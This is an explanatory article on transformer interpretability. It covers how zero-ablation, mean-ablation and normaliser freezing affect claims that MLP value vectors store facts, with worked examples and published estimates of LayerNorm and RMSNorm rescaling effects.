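# Removing neurons and value vectors from a transformer by zeroing or rescaling, and how the choice affects claims about where knowledge is stored

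## What does it mean to remove a neuron or a value vector?

Knowledge localisation means trying to find the parts that a language model relies on for a given fact or concept, such as a composer's birthplace. These parts may be parameters, the numbers fixed by training, or activations, the numbers the model computes for each input. Researchers usually look for them by ablation, which means replacing a component's activation or output while the model runs and measuring which answers get worse. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, describes localisation as a standard first step towards steering a model or editing its knowledge.

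The component being removed is a single neuron in a feed-forward layer, together with the vector that this neuron adds to the model's running computation. One line of code removes it by setting the neuron's activation to zero. The effect on the rest of the model depends on the architecture.

### From tokens to a prediction

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The smallest version of GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. It turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers and passes the vector through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to the vector. The running total at a token position is called the residual stream.

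Layers of two kinds alternate in the stack. An attention layer carries information from one token position to another, through several heads that work in parallel. An MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron; many papers write "feed-forward layer") applies the same computation to each position separately. If $h_0$ is the vector for the token itself, and $A_k$ and $M_k$ are the outputs of the $k$-th attention and MLP layers, the residual stream after $\ell$ layers of each kind is

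$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (A_k + M_k).$$

Nothing in this sum overwrites anything else. A later layer can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its opposite.

To predict the next token, the model computes the dot product of the final vector $h_L$ with a learned vector $e_w$ for every token $w$ in the vocabulary. The result, $e_w \cdot h_L$, is the logit of $w$ (leaving aside one normalising step for now). The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so that the probabilities sum to one.

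Because logits are sums, one can calculate how any single addition to the residual stream changes them. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) shows that adding a vector $u$ adds $e_w \cdot u$ to the logit of token $w$, and so multiplies the token's weight in the softmax by $\exp(e_w \cdot u)$. If $e_w \cdot u = 2$, the weight becomes about 7.4 times as large, before the softmax divides by the total. This contribution is called the vector's direct effect on the token, because it reaches the logits through the residual stream without passing through later layers.

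### The MLP layer as a sum of value vectors

An MLP layer in its original form has two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, treat the matrices as lists of vectors. The first holds a key vector $k_j$ for each neuron $j$, and the second, the down-projection, holds a value vector $v_j$ for each neuron. For an input $x$ the layer computes

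$$m_j = f(x \cdot k_j), \qquad M = \sum_j m_j v_j.$$

The function $f$ may be ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, or a smoother function such as GELU. The neuron's activation $m_j$ varies from token to token and multiplies the value vector in the sum. The value vector consists of trained parameters, so it is the same on every input, and it has as many entries as the residual stream that the layer adds to. The small GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 MLP layers, so it has 36,864 value vectors in all.

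Many descriptions leave out the bias terms. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes them, which adds a fixed vector $b$ to the output. The layer would still add $b$ to the residual stream even if every coefficient were zero.

Recent models mostly use a gated MLP, with three matrices in place of two. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried several such designs. The one he called SwiGLU later entered the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen model families, as *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) recounts. Each neuron here has two vectors on the input side, a gate vector $g_j$ and an up vector $u_j$, and its coefficient is a product:

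$$m_j = \mathrm{Swish}(x \cdot g_j)\,(x \cdot u_j), \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

*Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024) calls the three matrices the gate projection, up projection and down projection, as most code does. Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048, to offset the additional matrix, and still got a lower prediction error than with ReLU (a log-perplexity of 1.636 against 1.677 on held-out text). He offered no explanation for the improvement.

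Even with the gate, $M$ is still a sum of coefficients times value vectors, and the value vectors are still in the down-projection. Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) rely on this in *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models* when they treat LLaMA's gate and up matrices together as the keys and apply the same masking procedure to old and new designs.

A ReLU coefficient is never negative and is often exactly zero. In the 16-layer model that Geva and Schuster's group studied, between 10 and 50 per cent of the 4,096 neurons in a layer were active on a typical input. A SwiGLU coefficient can have either sign and any size. It may be close to zero, but it is exactly zero only if one of the two dot products is. Setting a coefficient to zero therefore puts a ReLU neuron in a state it is often in anyway, whereas a SwiGLU neuron is almost never at exactly zero.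 This is one reason researchers disagree about which value should replace a removed activation.

### What a zero removes

Suppose a researcher wants to remove the neurons in some set $S$. Hong and colleagues do it by setting $m_j$ to zero for every $j$ in $S$, which leaves

$$M' = \sum_{j \notin S} m_j v_j = M - \sum_{j \in S} m_j v_j.$$

Setting the value vectors to zero instead gives the same $M'$, because $0 \cdot v_j$ and $m_j \cdot 0$ are both the zero vector. The layer's other coefficients don't change, since each depends only on the layer's input and its own key. So "removing a neuron" and "removing a value vector" change the layer's output in the same way. The same is true of partial removal, where halving a coefficient has the same effect as halving its value vector.

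Zeroing $v_j$ changes the stored model and so applies to every token of every text, whereas a researcher can zero $m_j$ during a run for just one prompt or one token position. Zeroing $m_j$ at every position gives the same result as zeroing $v_j$.

Zeroing the key vector also gives $M'$ if the neuron has no input bias and the activation function is ReLU, GELU or Swish, since these all map zero to zero. If the neuron has an input bias $b_j$, its coefficient becomes $f(b_j)$ on every input, so it adds the constant vector $f(b_j)v_j$ to the residual stream.

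Deleting a single weight is a much finer operation than any of these. A value vector in the small GPT-2 has 768 entries. Zeroing one of them changes one coordinate of the layer's output, and the neuron still contributes to the other 767. Zeroing one entry of a key vector usually shifts the neuron's coefficient a little and removes nothing outright.

Removing a whole component is a coarser intervention. Removing an entire MLP layer removes all of its value vectors at once, and also the output bias if the researcher zeroes the layer's output rather than only its coefficients. An attention head adds to the residual stream a mixture computed from the vectors at other token positions, rather than fixed vectors, so removing it cuts a route by which one part of a text influences another. If accuracy then drops, it may be because the fact no longer reaches the position where the model needs it, wherever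 the fact came from.

A mask can remove many value vectors at once. Hong and colleagues leave the first five layers intact, because damage there can impair a model's basic handling of text, and remove 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 per cent of the value vectors in the later layers. Such an experiment measures the combined effect of removing hundreds or thousands of terms from each sum.

### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

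A normaliser, the step set aside above, sits between the residual stream and the next layer. It divides the vector at each token position by a measure of that vector's size and passes the result to the layer. Another normaliser usually comes before the final comparison with the vocabulary.

The older of the two common kinds is LayerNorm, which Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced to speed up training. For a vector $x$ with $d$ entries,

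$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = g \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + b, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i - \mu)^2}.$$

It subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by their standard deviation. The gain $g$ and the bias $b$ are learned vectors, and $\odot$ stands for multiplication entry by entry. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, argued that subtracting the mean contributes little to LayerNorm's success, and dropped it:

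$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = g \odot \frac{x}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2}.$$

Implementations usually add a small constant under the root to avoid division by zero, as in *Variance Control via Weight Rescaling in LLM Pre-training* (2025).

With a gain of 1 and no bias, LayerNorm maps the vector $(3, 1, -1, 1)$ to roughly $(1.41, 0, -1.41, 0)$, because the vector's mean is 1 and its standard deviation is about 1.41. RMSNorm with the same gain divides by the root mean square, about 1.73, and returns roughly $(1.73, 0.58, -0.58, 0.58)$. Doubling the input to $(6, 2, -2, 2)$ leaves both outputs unchanged because the divisor doubles too, so both normalizations discard the input's length. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) describes this geometrically for RMSNorm, whose outputs all lie on an ellipsoid around the origin with a shape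 that depends only on the learned gain. Unlike RMSNorm, LayerNorm also discards any constant added to all entries.

Normalisation doesn't change the length of the residual stream itself, because the layer receives a normalised copy and adds its output to the original. But the longer the stream is, the more weakly the next layer receives a component of a given size, such as a value vector.

Most accounts of the transformer leave LayerNorm out of their formulas. Barez and colleagues do so openly, explaining that for a fixed input, most of its operations can be folded into neighbouring matrices, leaving a single number that rescales all the contributions. Geva and colleagues also omitted LayerNorm from their 2022 derivation, and checked separately that their findings held with it. The simplification is reasonable for describing an intact model on a given text, but an ablation changes the vector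 from which LayerNorm computes that number.

### From key-value memory to stored fact

The terms "key" and "value" come from an analogy with memory. A key-value memory compares a query with a list of keys, gives each matching key a weight, and returns the weighted sum of the associated values. According to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022), the transformer's designers had pointed out that the feed-forward block can be read this way. Geva and colleagues then asked in 2020 what such memories would contain.

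They noted that earlier neural memories use a softmax, which forces the weights to sum to one, while the coefficients of an MLP have no such constraint. As a result, deleting an entry from a softmax memory increases the remaining weights until they again sum to one, whereas deleting one from an MLP removes its term from the sum and leaves the other coefficients unchanged.

The experiment used a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. The researchers drew ten keys at random from each layer and retrieved the 25 text fragments that gave each key its highest coefficients. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns in the fragments and found at least one for every key, and 3.6 on average. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to surface features, such as a particular last word, while keys in the upper layers more often responded to a topic, such as television shows.

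The evidence about value vectors is weaker. The researchers read each value vector as a ranking of the vocabulary and compared its top token with the word that followed the text fragment that most strongly activated the corresponding key. Up to layer 10, the two almost never agreed. From layer 11, agreement rose to 3.5 per cent, thousands of times higher than chance (0.0004 per cent), but the great majority of value vectors still had no match.

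The 2022 paper used a looser test, checking whether the 30 tokens that a value vector promotes most share a theme. Annotators could assign 55 per cent of these top tokens to a concept in the Wikipedia model and 37 per cent in GPT-2, compared with 23 and 16 per cent for random vectors. Raising the coefficients of ten value vectors in GPT-2 also cut the toxicity of its output by almost half. This is good evidence that value vectors influence what a model writes, but only removing a particular vector can test whether the model needs it to recall a particular fact.

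Hong and colleagues treat each value vector as a basic unit of knowledge storage, so zeroing the vectors that store a fact should delete it. They infer that certain value vectors stored a fact if the model could answer questions about it before those vectors were zeroed but not afterwards.

Some of the difficulties with this are well known. In the 2020 experiment, an MLP layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every individual memory in the layer in at least 68 per cent of cases, so the layer's prediction usually came from combining many vectors. A single neuron may also respond to several unrelated concepts. Barez and colleagues add that a transformer can hold the same information in several places at once, and that a component with a strong causal effect may be only a small part of the mechanism. They call localisation only a useful starting point. Hong and colleagues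 set out partly to measure the overlap between concepts.

These objections concern how knowledge is spread over vectors, and they rest on the assumption that the model fails after masking because it has lost knowledge. But zeroing the terms $m_j v_j$ generally also changes the mean and length of the layer's output, so the next normaliser divides by a different number. The model may then answer wrongly because later layers receive everything else at an unusual strength.

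## Why can setting a coefficient to zero change more than the knowledge removed?

Setting a neuron's coefficient to zero removes what the coefficient signalled about the particular input. It also removes the neuron's average contribution across all inputs and changes the length of the layer's output vector. A researcher looking for stored knowledge is interested in the input-specific signal, but any of these three changes can alter the model's answer.

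### The signal and the average

Let $\bar m_j$ be the neuron's average coefficient over a large sample of text. The vector that zeroing removes is then a sum of two parts:

$$m_j v_j = (m_j - \bar m_j)\,v_j + \bar m_j v_j.$$

The contribution $m_j v_j$ is the sum of $(m_j - \bar m_j)\,v_j$, which varies with the input, and $\bar m_j v_j$, which is the same at every token. The constant part works like a bias, and the later layers were trained with it in place. If a coefficient averages 3.0 and is 3.1 on the prompt being studied, zeroing it removes both the input-dependent $0.1\,v_j$ and the constant $3.0\,v_j$. Mean-ablation, which sets the coefficient to $\bar m_j$, would remove only the $0.1\,v_j$. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, describe mean-ablation as removing a neuron's contextual information while maintaining its average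 contribution.

How much the average matters depends on the neuron. A ReLU coefficient is never negative, so its average is above zero unless the neuron never fires. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) found that most of the corresponding values in attention layers are spread roughly symmetrically around zero, with a minority centred elsewhere. They left out MLP neurons because an activation function that favours positive values makes the analysis harder. They hypothesise that a neuron has a default value, usually zero, and departs from it when the input contains features the neuron responds to. Ablation would then harm performance both by removing information and by producing activations unlike any the model had in training, and this second harm would grow with the distance between the replacement value and the default. *How Much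 Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) makes the same objection more generally, calling zero an arbitrary value to the model that nobody has reason to expect to be neutral.

Setting a coefficient to zero can even send later layers a strong signal. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) used pairs of true and false statements to place every possible replacement value on a scale, where +1 is the neuron's coefficient on the given statement, −1 is its coefficient on the opposite statement, and 0 is the midpoint. Zeroing the neuron lands on the midpoint only if the two coefficients average to zero. Suppose the coefficient is 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one. The midpoint is then 4, and each statement's coefficient is 1 away from it. A coefficient of zero is 4 away, on the false statement's side, so zeroing the neuron on the true statement sends later layers a "false"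 signal four times as strong as the false statement itself produces.

### When a removal shortens the residual stream

Let $r$ be the residual stream at some token position and $u$ the vector to remove from it, which may be a single term $m_j v_j$ or the sum of all the terms under a mask. The squared length afterwards is

$$|r-u|^2 = |r|^2 - 2\,r\cdot u + |u|^2.$$

The stream gets shorter if $2\,r\cdot u > |u|^2$. Since $r \cdot u = |r||u|\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors, dividing by $2|r||u|$ turns this into

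$$\cos\theta > \frac{|u|}{2|r|}.$$

If $u$ is one tenth as long as the stream $r$, removing it shortens the stream whenever the cosine between them exceeds 0.05. $u$ is itself part of $r$, which helps meet this condition. If $r = s + u$, where $s$ is everything else in the stream, the condition becomes $s \cdot u > -|u|^2/2$, which holds even when $u$ is at right angles to $s$. Removing $u$ lengthens the stream only when $s$ points against $u$ strongly enough, for instance because another component was cancelling $u$.

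*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives a further reason to expect that removing a component will shorten the residual stream vector in practice. Several components often push towards the same prediction, so their outputs tend to align with the stream and with one another, especially on tokens where the removed component contributes strongly to the correct answer.

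This applies to deletion, but swapping in a value from an opposite input, as Ahmad and colleagues did, may make the stream longer. The swap adds a multiple of the write vector to the stream, and the squared term in the expansion grows with the square of that multiple, so a large enough swap outweighs any shortening.

The length of $u$ depends on the directions of the masked vectors as well as their number. A hundred vectors of equal length add up to a vector ten times as long as each if they are at right angles to one another, and a hundred times as long if they all point the same way. Two masks of the same size can therefore change the scale by very different amounts.

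For LayerNorm the same condition holds once one has subtracted from $r$ and from $u$ the mean of its own entries. (This is a mean across the entries of one vector. It has nothing to do with the average coefficient $\bar m_j$, which runs over texts.)

### The effect on the logits

Rushing and Nanda worked out what a changed divisor does to a prediction in the simplest case, where the ablated component belongs to the last layer and only the final normaliser stands between it and the logits. Let $S$ be the normaliser's divisor in the intact model and $S'$ the divisor after the ablation. Let $L$ be the direction in the stream that raises the logit of a given token, with the normaliser's learned gain already multiplied in. Leaving out the bias, the token's logit is $r\cdot L/S$. If the ablation changes the stream by $\Delta$, which is $-u$ for a deletion, the new logit is

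$$\frac{(r+\Delta)\cdot L}{S'} = \frac{S}{S'}\left(\frac{r\cdot L}{S} + \frac{\Delta\cdot L}{S}\right).$$

Inside the brackets are the old logit and the change in the component's direct effect, measured with the old divisor. Subtracting the old logit from both sides gives

$$\text{change in logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\times \text{old logit} \;+\; \frac{S}{S'}\times \text{change in direct effect}.$$

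If the divisor stays the same, the ratio $S/S'$ is 1 and only the change in direct effect remains. If the stream gets shorter, $S/S'$ exceeds 1 and scales up the old logit. Even a ratio close to 1 can matter, because the old logit combines contributions from all the components and is usually much larger than the direct effect of one.

For example, suppose the stream is $(2,1,2)$, which has length 3, and the normaliser divides it by its length. (Dividing by the root mean square instead would multiply every logit by the same constant.) The logit of answer A is 6 times the first normalised coordinate and the logit of answer B is 6 times the second, so the logits are 4 and 2. If these are the only two answers, the gap of 2 gives A a probability of $1/(1+e^{-2}) = 0.881$.

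A value vector that wrote only $(0,0,2)$ had no direct effect on A or B, because neither answer depends on the third coordinate. Removing it still changes the logits, to 5.37 and 2.68, because the stream becomes $(2,1,0)$ and its length falls to $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$. The gap grows to 2.68 and the probability of A to 0.936. The formula gives the same result. Since $S/S'$ is 1.34 and the change in direct effect is zero, the gap grows by 0.34 times its old value of 2.

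In the reverse case, removing a neuron lowers the model's confidence. Suppose the stream is $(2,1,0)$ because one neuron writes $(0,0,-2)$ and cancels a contribution of $(0,0,2)$ from an earlier layer. Removing that neuron makes the stream longer, and the probability of A falls from 0.936 to 0.881. An experimenter who measured only the probability might conclude that the neuron held part of the evidence for A.

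A change of scale can also hide a loss. Removing $(0.2, 0.1, 0.2)$ from the original stream shrinks each coordinate and the length by a tenth. The logits don't change, although the removed vector had a direct effect of 0.4 on A and 0.2 on B. In general, a logit stays the same whenever the removed vector's share of it equals the fraction by which the divisor shrinks.

Freezing the normaliser, so that it divides by the same value as in the intact model, is one way to remove the change of divisor from the comparison. In the example, it divides $(2,1,0)$ by 3, and the logits return to 4 and 2. The gap is 2 again, which is the right result for measuring what the removed vector contributed directly.

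### Ranking and probability

The final normaliser divides the whole residual stream by one number, so changing that number multiplies all the logits by the same positive factor. The ranking of tokens stays the same, but their probabilities change because the softmax depends on the gaps between logits. This has the same effect as changing the sampling temperature. A factor above 1 makes the distribution more peaked, and a factor below 1 flattens it.

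The effect of a changed divisor at the final normaliser therefore depends on the measure. By itself, the change cannot affect whether the correct single-token answer comes first, but it can alter that answer's probability, the prediction loss and the logit gap. It can also reorder answers of several tokens, even when the ranking of tokens at each position stays the same. This is because an answer's probability is a product over positions, and the change alters the sharpness of the distribution at each one.

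LayerNorm's bias is an exception to the rule about rankings. The model adds the bias after dividing, so its contribution to each logit is the same whatever the divisor. Suppose A gets a logit of 2 from the stream, while B gets 1 from the stream and 1.2 from the bias. B leads by 2.2 to 2. Multiply the stream's share by 1.34, as in the example, and A leads by 2.68 to 2.54. Most RMSNorm layers have no bias, so this reversal cannot happen in them.

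Ahmad and colleagues found neurons whose contribution to a true-or-false verdict changed from opposing it to supporting it when they disturbed another neuron upstream. They ruled out rescaling at the final normaliser as the cause, because its factor is positive and can change the size of a contribution but not its sign. In the cases they audited, they put rescaling's share of the effect at 4.5 per cent at most. Their interventions were swaps, however, and they say that the audit does not carry over to deletions.

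The vector $(0,0,2)$ has counterparts in real models. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* describes neurons in the last layer with large value vectors and almost no direct effect on any particular token. When the researchers behind *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) raised the activation of one of these "entropy neurons", the divisor of the final LayerNorm rose sharply and the model's predictions became less certain, while the order of the tokens largely stayed the same. (Entropy is a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability.)

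Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied the matrix that turns the stream into logits in the small GPT-2. About a dozen of its 768 input directions have almost no influence on its output, and entropy neurons write almost entirely along those directions. The researchers then fixed each neuron at its average activation and measured the change in loss twice, once with the normaliser free to respond and once with its divisor frozen. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two measurements did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons they differed substantially, and in some cases only a small fraction of the effect remained when the divisor was frozen. The comparison used mean-ablation, so it is weak evidence of how much zeroing would change the divisor, but it establishes that some neurons act mainly through the normaliser. The researchers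 also found such neurons in LLaMA2 7B and several other models.

Baroni and colleagues tested the same mechanism by replacing the varying LayerNorm divisors in GPT-2 models with constants, fine-tuning the models during the process so that they kept working. Mean-ablating each of the three strongest entropy neurons raised the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version with constant divisors. Fine-tuning may explain part of this difference, since the effect also weakened, though it did not vanish, in a control model that had the same fine-tuning and kept its LayerNorm.

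*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports a similar pattern for directions found with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into more interpretable parts. Some directions with little direct influence on the logits still changed the entropy of the predictions, apparently through RMSNorm, but others of the same kind had a negligible effect.

### How an earlier normaliser can change the answer

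A normaliser in the middle of the model also scales everything left in the stream by a common factor, but the next layer applies nonlinear functions, whose outputs depend on the size of their inputs.

We can add a ReLU neuron to the three-coordinate example, in a layer after the removal. It takes the first normalised coordinate as input and fires only above a threshold of 0.8. In the intact model that coordinate is $2/3 \approx 0.667$, so the neuron does not fire. After the removal of $(0,0,2)$ it is $2/\sqrt5 \approx 0.894$, and the neuron fires with an activation of 0.094. If its value vector writes 15 times this activation towards B, it adds 1.42 to the second coordinate, and the stream becomes $(2, 2.42, 0)$. The final logits are now 3.83 for A and 4.62 for B, so B wins, and the probability of A has dropped from 0.881 to 0.311.

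Removing the vector changes this model's answer from correct to wrong, even though the vector contained nothing about either answer. The standard inference from masking, that the removed vector stored the fact, would be mistaken here. The numbers are contrived, and a real layer has thousands of neurons whose responses may partly cancel.

Other parts of a transformer have no threshold but are still sensitive to scale. In a gated MLP, the coefficient of a neuron whose gate is strongly open is close to the product of two dot products, so multiplying the input by 1.34 multiplies the coefficient by about $1.34^2$, or 1.8. An attention head scores a pair of token positions by taking the dot product of a vector from each, so if the surviving parts of both vectors grow by a factor of 1.34, the score also grows by a factor of 1.8. The head passes these scores through a softmax, and larger scores concentrate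 its attention on fewer tokens.

A ReLU neuron without a threshold would fire on the same inputs as before, only more strongly. This too can change the outcome. The layer adds its enlarged output to a residual stream that the normaliser has not enlarged, so the output is larger relative to what earlier layers added.

A removal in an earlier layer disturbs more of the model. Baroni and colleagues point out that each component affects almost every later component through the divisor. A removal early in the model changes the input to many later normalisers, including the last one, whereas a removal in the final MLP layer changes only the final divisor. The formula for the change in a logit is exact for a removal in the final MLP layer, but for earlier removals it omits any changes in what the intervening layers compute.

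### Freezing normalisers throughout the model

When a model has several normalisers, the experimenter has to freeze the earlier ones as well as the last. If only the last is frozen in the example with the additional neuron, that neuron still fires, and B still has the higher logit, at 4.83 to A's 4. If the earlier normaliser is frozen too, its output contains the original 0.667, so the neuron doesn't fire and A leads by 2.

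Holding the divisors fixed takes two runs. The researcher records the divisor of every normaliser at every token position while the intact model processes a prompt, then repeats the prompt with the ablation in place and substitutes the recorded divisors. For LayerNorm, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) distinguishes a "scale freeze", which fixes only the divisor, from a "full freeze", which also fixes the mean. The study looked for backup components in GPT-2 small, meaning parts whose contribution grows when others are removed, and tested whether rescaling had created the appearance of backups. It found that rescaling had not, because under a scale freeze the known backups kept about 81 per cent of their growth and the method identified them slightly better than before.

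Researchers also freeze divisors when they use gradients to estimate the effect of a removal instead of carrying it out. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) does this because an ordinary gradient includes the growth of the other components when one shrinks, which makes the removed component seem less important than it is.

Rushing and Nanda recommend freezing LayerNorm, or avoiding zero-ablation, to keep an ablated model closer to its normal operation. But freezing can also give later layers shorter vectors than any they received in training, because the normaliser no longer rescales its output to a standard length. In the example, the intact normaliser always returns a vector of length 1. The frozen one returns $(2,1,0)/3$, which keeps the old values of the surviving coordinates but has a length of only 0.745.

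Freezing the divisors during a deletion helped one model and harmed another in an experiment described in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026). The experiment deleted four selected coordinates at the inputs of certain attention layers, with ordinary and with frozen divisors. In a model of 340 million parameters, deletion cut the average score on four tasks from 28.9 to 4.5 per cent, and freezing brought it back up to 15.2. In a model of 1.3 billion parameters, freezing lowered the score from 28.9 to 22.3 per cent. The deleted coordinates were unusually large and are not value vectors, so the figures may not transfer to MLP masks. They are evidence against treating the frozen run as the true effect of a deletion and the ordinary run as a distorted one. The frozen run measures only what changes if the remaining coordinates keep their old strength.

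### Normalisers placed after the MLP

The models discussed so far normalise only the input to each layer, so zeroing some value vectors usually shrinks the output that the layer adds to the residual stream. Some models also normalise each layer's output. *Gemma 2* (2024), the technical report on a family of Google models, describes applying RMSNorm to both the input and the output of every attention and feed-forward layer to make training more stable.

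In such a layer the model adds $\mathrm{RMSNorm}(M)$ to the stream in place of $M$. Suppose a mask reduces the sum of value vectors from $M$ to $M'$. The exit normaliser now divides by the size of $M'$, so each surviving term reaches the stream multiplied by

$$\frac{\mathrm{RMS}(M)}{\mathrm{RMS}(M')}.$$

In a layer with an exit normaliser, if zeroing coefficients makes the sum $M$ smaller, the normaliser enlarges the remaining vectors. If its gains are equal on all coordinates, the layer's output keeps its usual length however many vectors are removed, as long as the mean square of the remaining sum is much larger than the small constant under the root. For example, removing half of a set of equally long, mutually orthogonal vectors shrinks $M$ to about 71 per cent of its length, so each remaining vector grows by a factor of 1.41. Without an exit normaliser, the remaining vectors would enter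 the stream at their original size.

Unlike rescaling at the end of the model, the exit normaliser enlarges only one layer's contributions and leaves the rest of the stream unchanged. It can therefore change the ranking of answers without involving any later neuron. Suppose the stream before the layer is $(0,4,0)$, where the first coordinate again favours A and the second favours B, and the layer's value vectors sum to $(3,0,4)$. This sum has length 5, so an exit normaliser that scales its input to length 5 leaves it unchanged. The stream becomes $(3,4,4)$, and the model answers B.

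Zeroing the vectors that wrote $(0,0,4)$ leaves the layer with $(3,0,0)$. Without an exit normaliser, the stream would be $(3,4,0)$ and the model would still answer B. With one, $(3,0,0)$ is rescaled to $(5,0,0)$, the stream becomes $(5,4,0)$, and the model answers A. Freezing the final normaliser doesn't change this answer, because it scales A and B by the same factor. To keep the answer at B, one would have to freeze the exit normaliser so that the layer still adds $(3,0,0)$.

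The same mask is a different intervention in the two designs. In a layer without an exit normaliser, zeroing more value vectors gradually reduces the layer's output to nothing. In Gemma 2, the normaliser keeps the output at full strength as vectors are removed, so a few that originally contributed little can end up dominating it. Gemma 2 also caps its final logits between −30 and 30. The cap preserves their order but compresses large logits more than small ones, so changing the final divisor doesn't multiply every gap between logits by the same factor, as it would without the cap.

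## How large is the scale effect in real models?

Published estimates of the scale effect range from almost nothing to about half of the change in logits from removing a component. Many come from research on self-repair, the observation that later parts of a model offset some of the damage from an ablation. A smaller normalization divisor can produce the same pattern without any later layer responding, because it enlarges everything that is left.

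### Removing one attention head

In 2024, Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair as the gap between the expected and observed change in the correct next token's logit when a head is removed. If a head's direct effect on that logit is 0.5, removing it would lower the logit by 0.5 if nothing else changed. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They tested individual heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models on up to a million tokens of the Pile, the text collection used to train Pythia. Because each head matters on few tokens, they focused on the 2 per cent where its direct effect was largest. They usually used resample ablation, which replaces a head's output with its output on unrelated text.

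The divisor's effect can be isolated by ablating heads in the last layer of Pythia-160M. In Pythia, the attention and MLP layers of a block read the same input, so no MLP layer processes the output of the last heads. Only the final normaliser processes their output before the logits, so any self-repair must come from its divisor. For one head, the divisor shrank on 90.66 per cent of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 98.75 per cent under mean ablation and 100 per cent under zero ablation.

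The high figure for mean-ablation suggests that keeping a head's average output does not preserve the length of the residual stream vector, because the signal that mean-ablation removes also tends to point in that vector's direction.

The percentages show how often the divisor shrank, but not by how much. According to the researchers' appendix, zeroing a last-layer head shortens the residual stream by about 5 per cent. They don't find this surprising, because the stream grows roughly exponentially from layer to layer and late heads have to write large vectors to add to it. Shortening the stream by 5 per cent makes the surviving logits about 1.05 times as large, so a 10-logit gap between two tokens becomes about 10.5. By comparison, Rushing and Nanda regard a direct effect above 1 as significant and rarely saw one as high as 4.

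The enlargement can outweigh the loss. By the logit formula in the previous section, a 5 per cent smaller divisor raises the correct logit whenever the removed head supplied less than 5 per cent of it. A logit of 12 to which the head contributed 0.5 would rise to about 12.1. Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing another last-layer head of Pythia-160M sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head's direct effect was positive. Anyone ranking heads by the damage their removal causes would conclude that this head worked against the right answer.

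In GPT-2 small, zeroing one last-layer head changed the divisor more than the other two ablations did. For a second head, all three changed it by similar amounts, so zeroing is not always the most disruptive choice. Both heads were chosen because they showed the effect well.

The paper's best-known figure, 30 per cent, is an attempt to summarise the effect across many heads. For each token, the researchers subtracted the changes in the direct effects of later heads and MLP layers from the total self-repair, and attributed the remainder to the final normaliser. They divided this remainder by the removed head's original direct effect, counted negative values as 0 and values above 100 per cent as 100, and averaged the results. The average was around 30 per cent in many layers of most models.

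Rushing and Nanda capped the values because dividing by a direct effect close to zero gives enormous ratios. But capping makes the average ambiguous, because it would also be 30 per cent if the normaliser fully made up for the loss of the head on 30 per cent of tokens and did nothing on the rest. They note a similar reading and advise treating the number as a sign that the effect exists, without relying on its exact value.

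Elsewhere, the paper describes the 30 per cent as a share of self-repair rather than of the direct effect. If a head has a direct effect of 1 and the model repairs 0.6 of it, a contribution of 0.3 from the normaliser is 30 per cent of the direct effect but half of the self-repair. The calculation in the paper's appendix supports only 30 per cent of the direct effect.

Baroni and colleagues measured the divisor's influence on all the attention heads of GPT-2 small. They subtracted each head's output from the final residual stream and computed the change in the correct token's logit, first with the normaliser's divisor recomputed and then with it fixed at its original value. The subtraction happens after the last layer, so it changes no other layer's output, and the two results differ only because of the divisor. Over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the average difference was 49 per cent of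 the average size of the effect with the recomputed divisor (95 per cent confidence interval 30 to 66).

This experiment deletes a head's output entirely, so it is closer to zero-ablation than the experiment behind Rushing and Nanda's 30 per cent figure. It also covers ordinary tokens. On most text, many heads contribute almost nothing to the correct token, and the change in the normalisation divisor may be nearly the whole effect of deleting them. The 49 per cent figure therefore doesn't mean that rescaling accounts for half the apparent importance of a head that contributes strongly.

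### Neurons that act through the final normaliser

For most single MLP neurons, the scale effect at the final normaliser seems small. Entropy neurons are the exception, as Stolfo and colleagues' comparison in the previous section showed.

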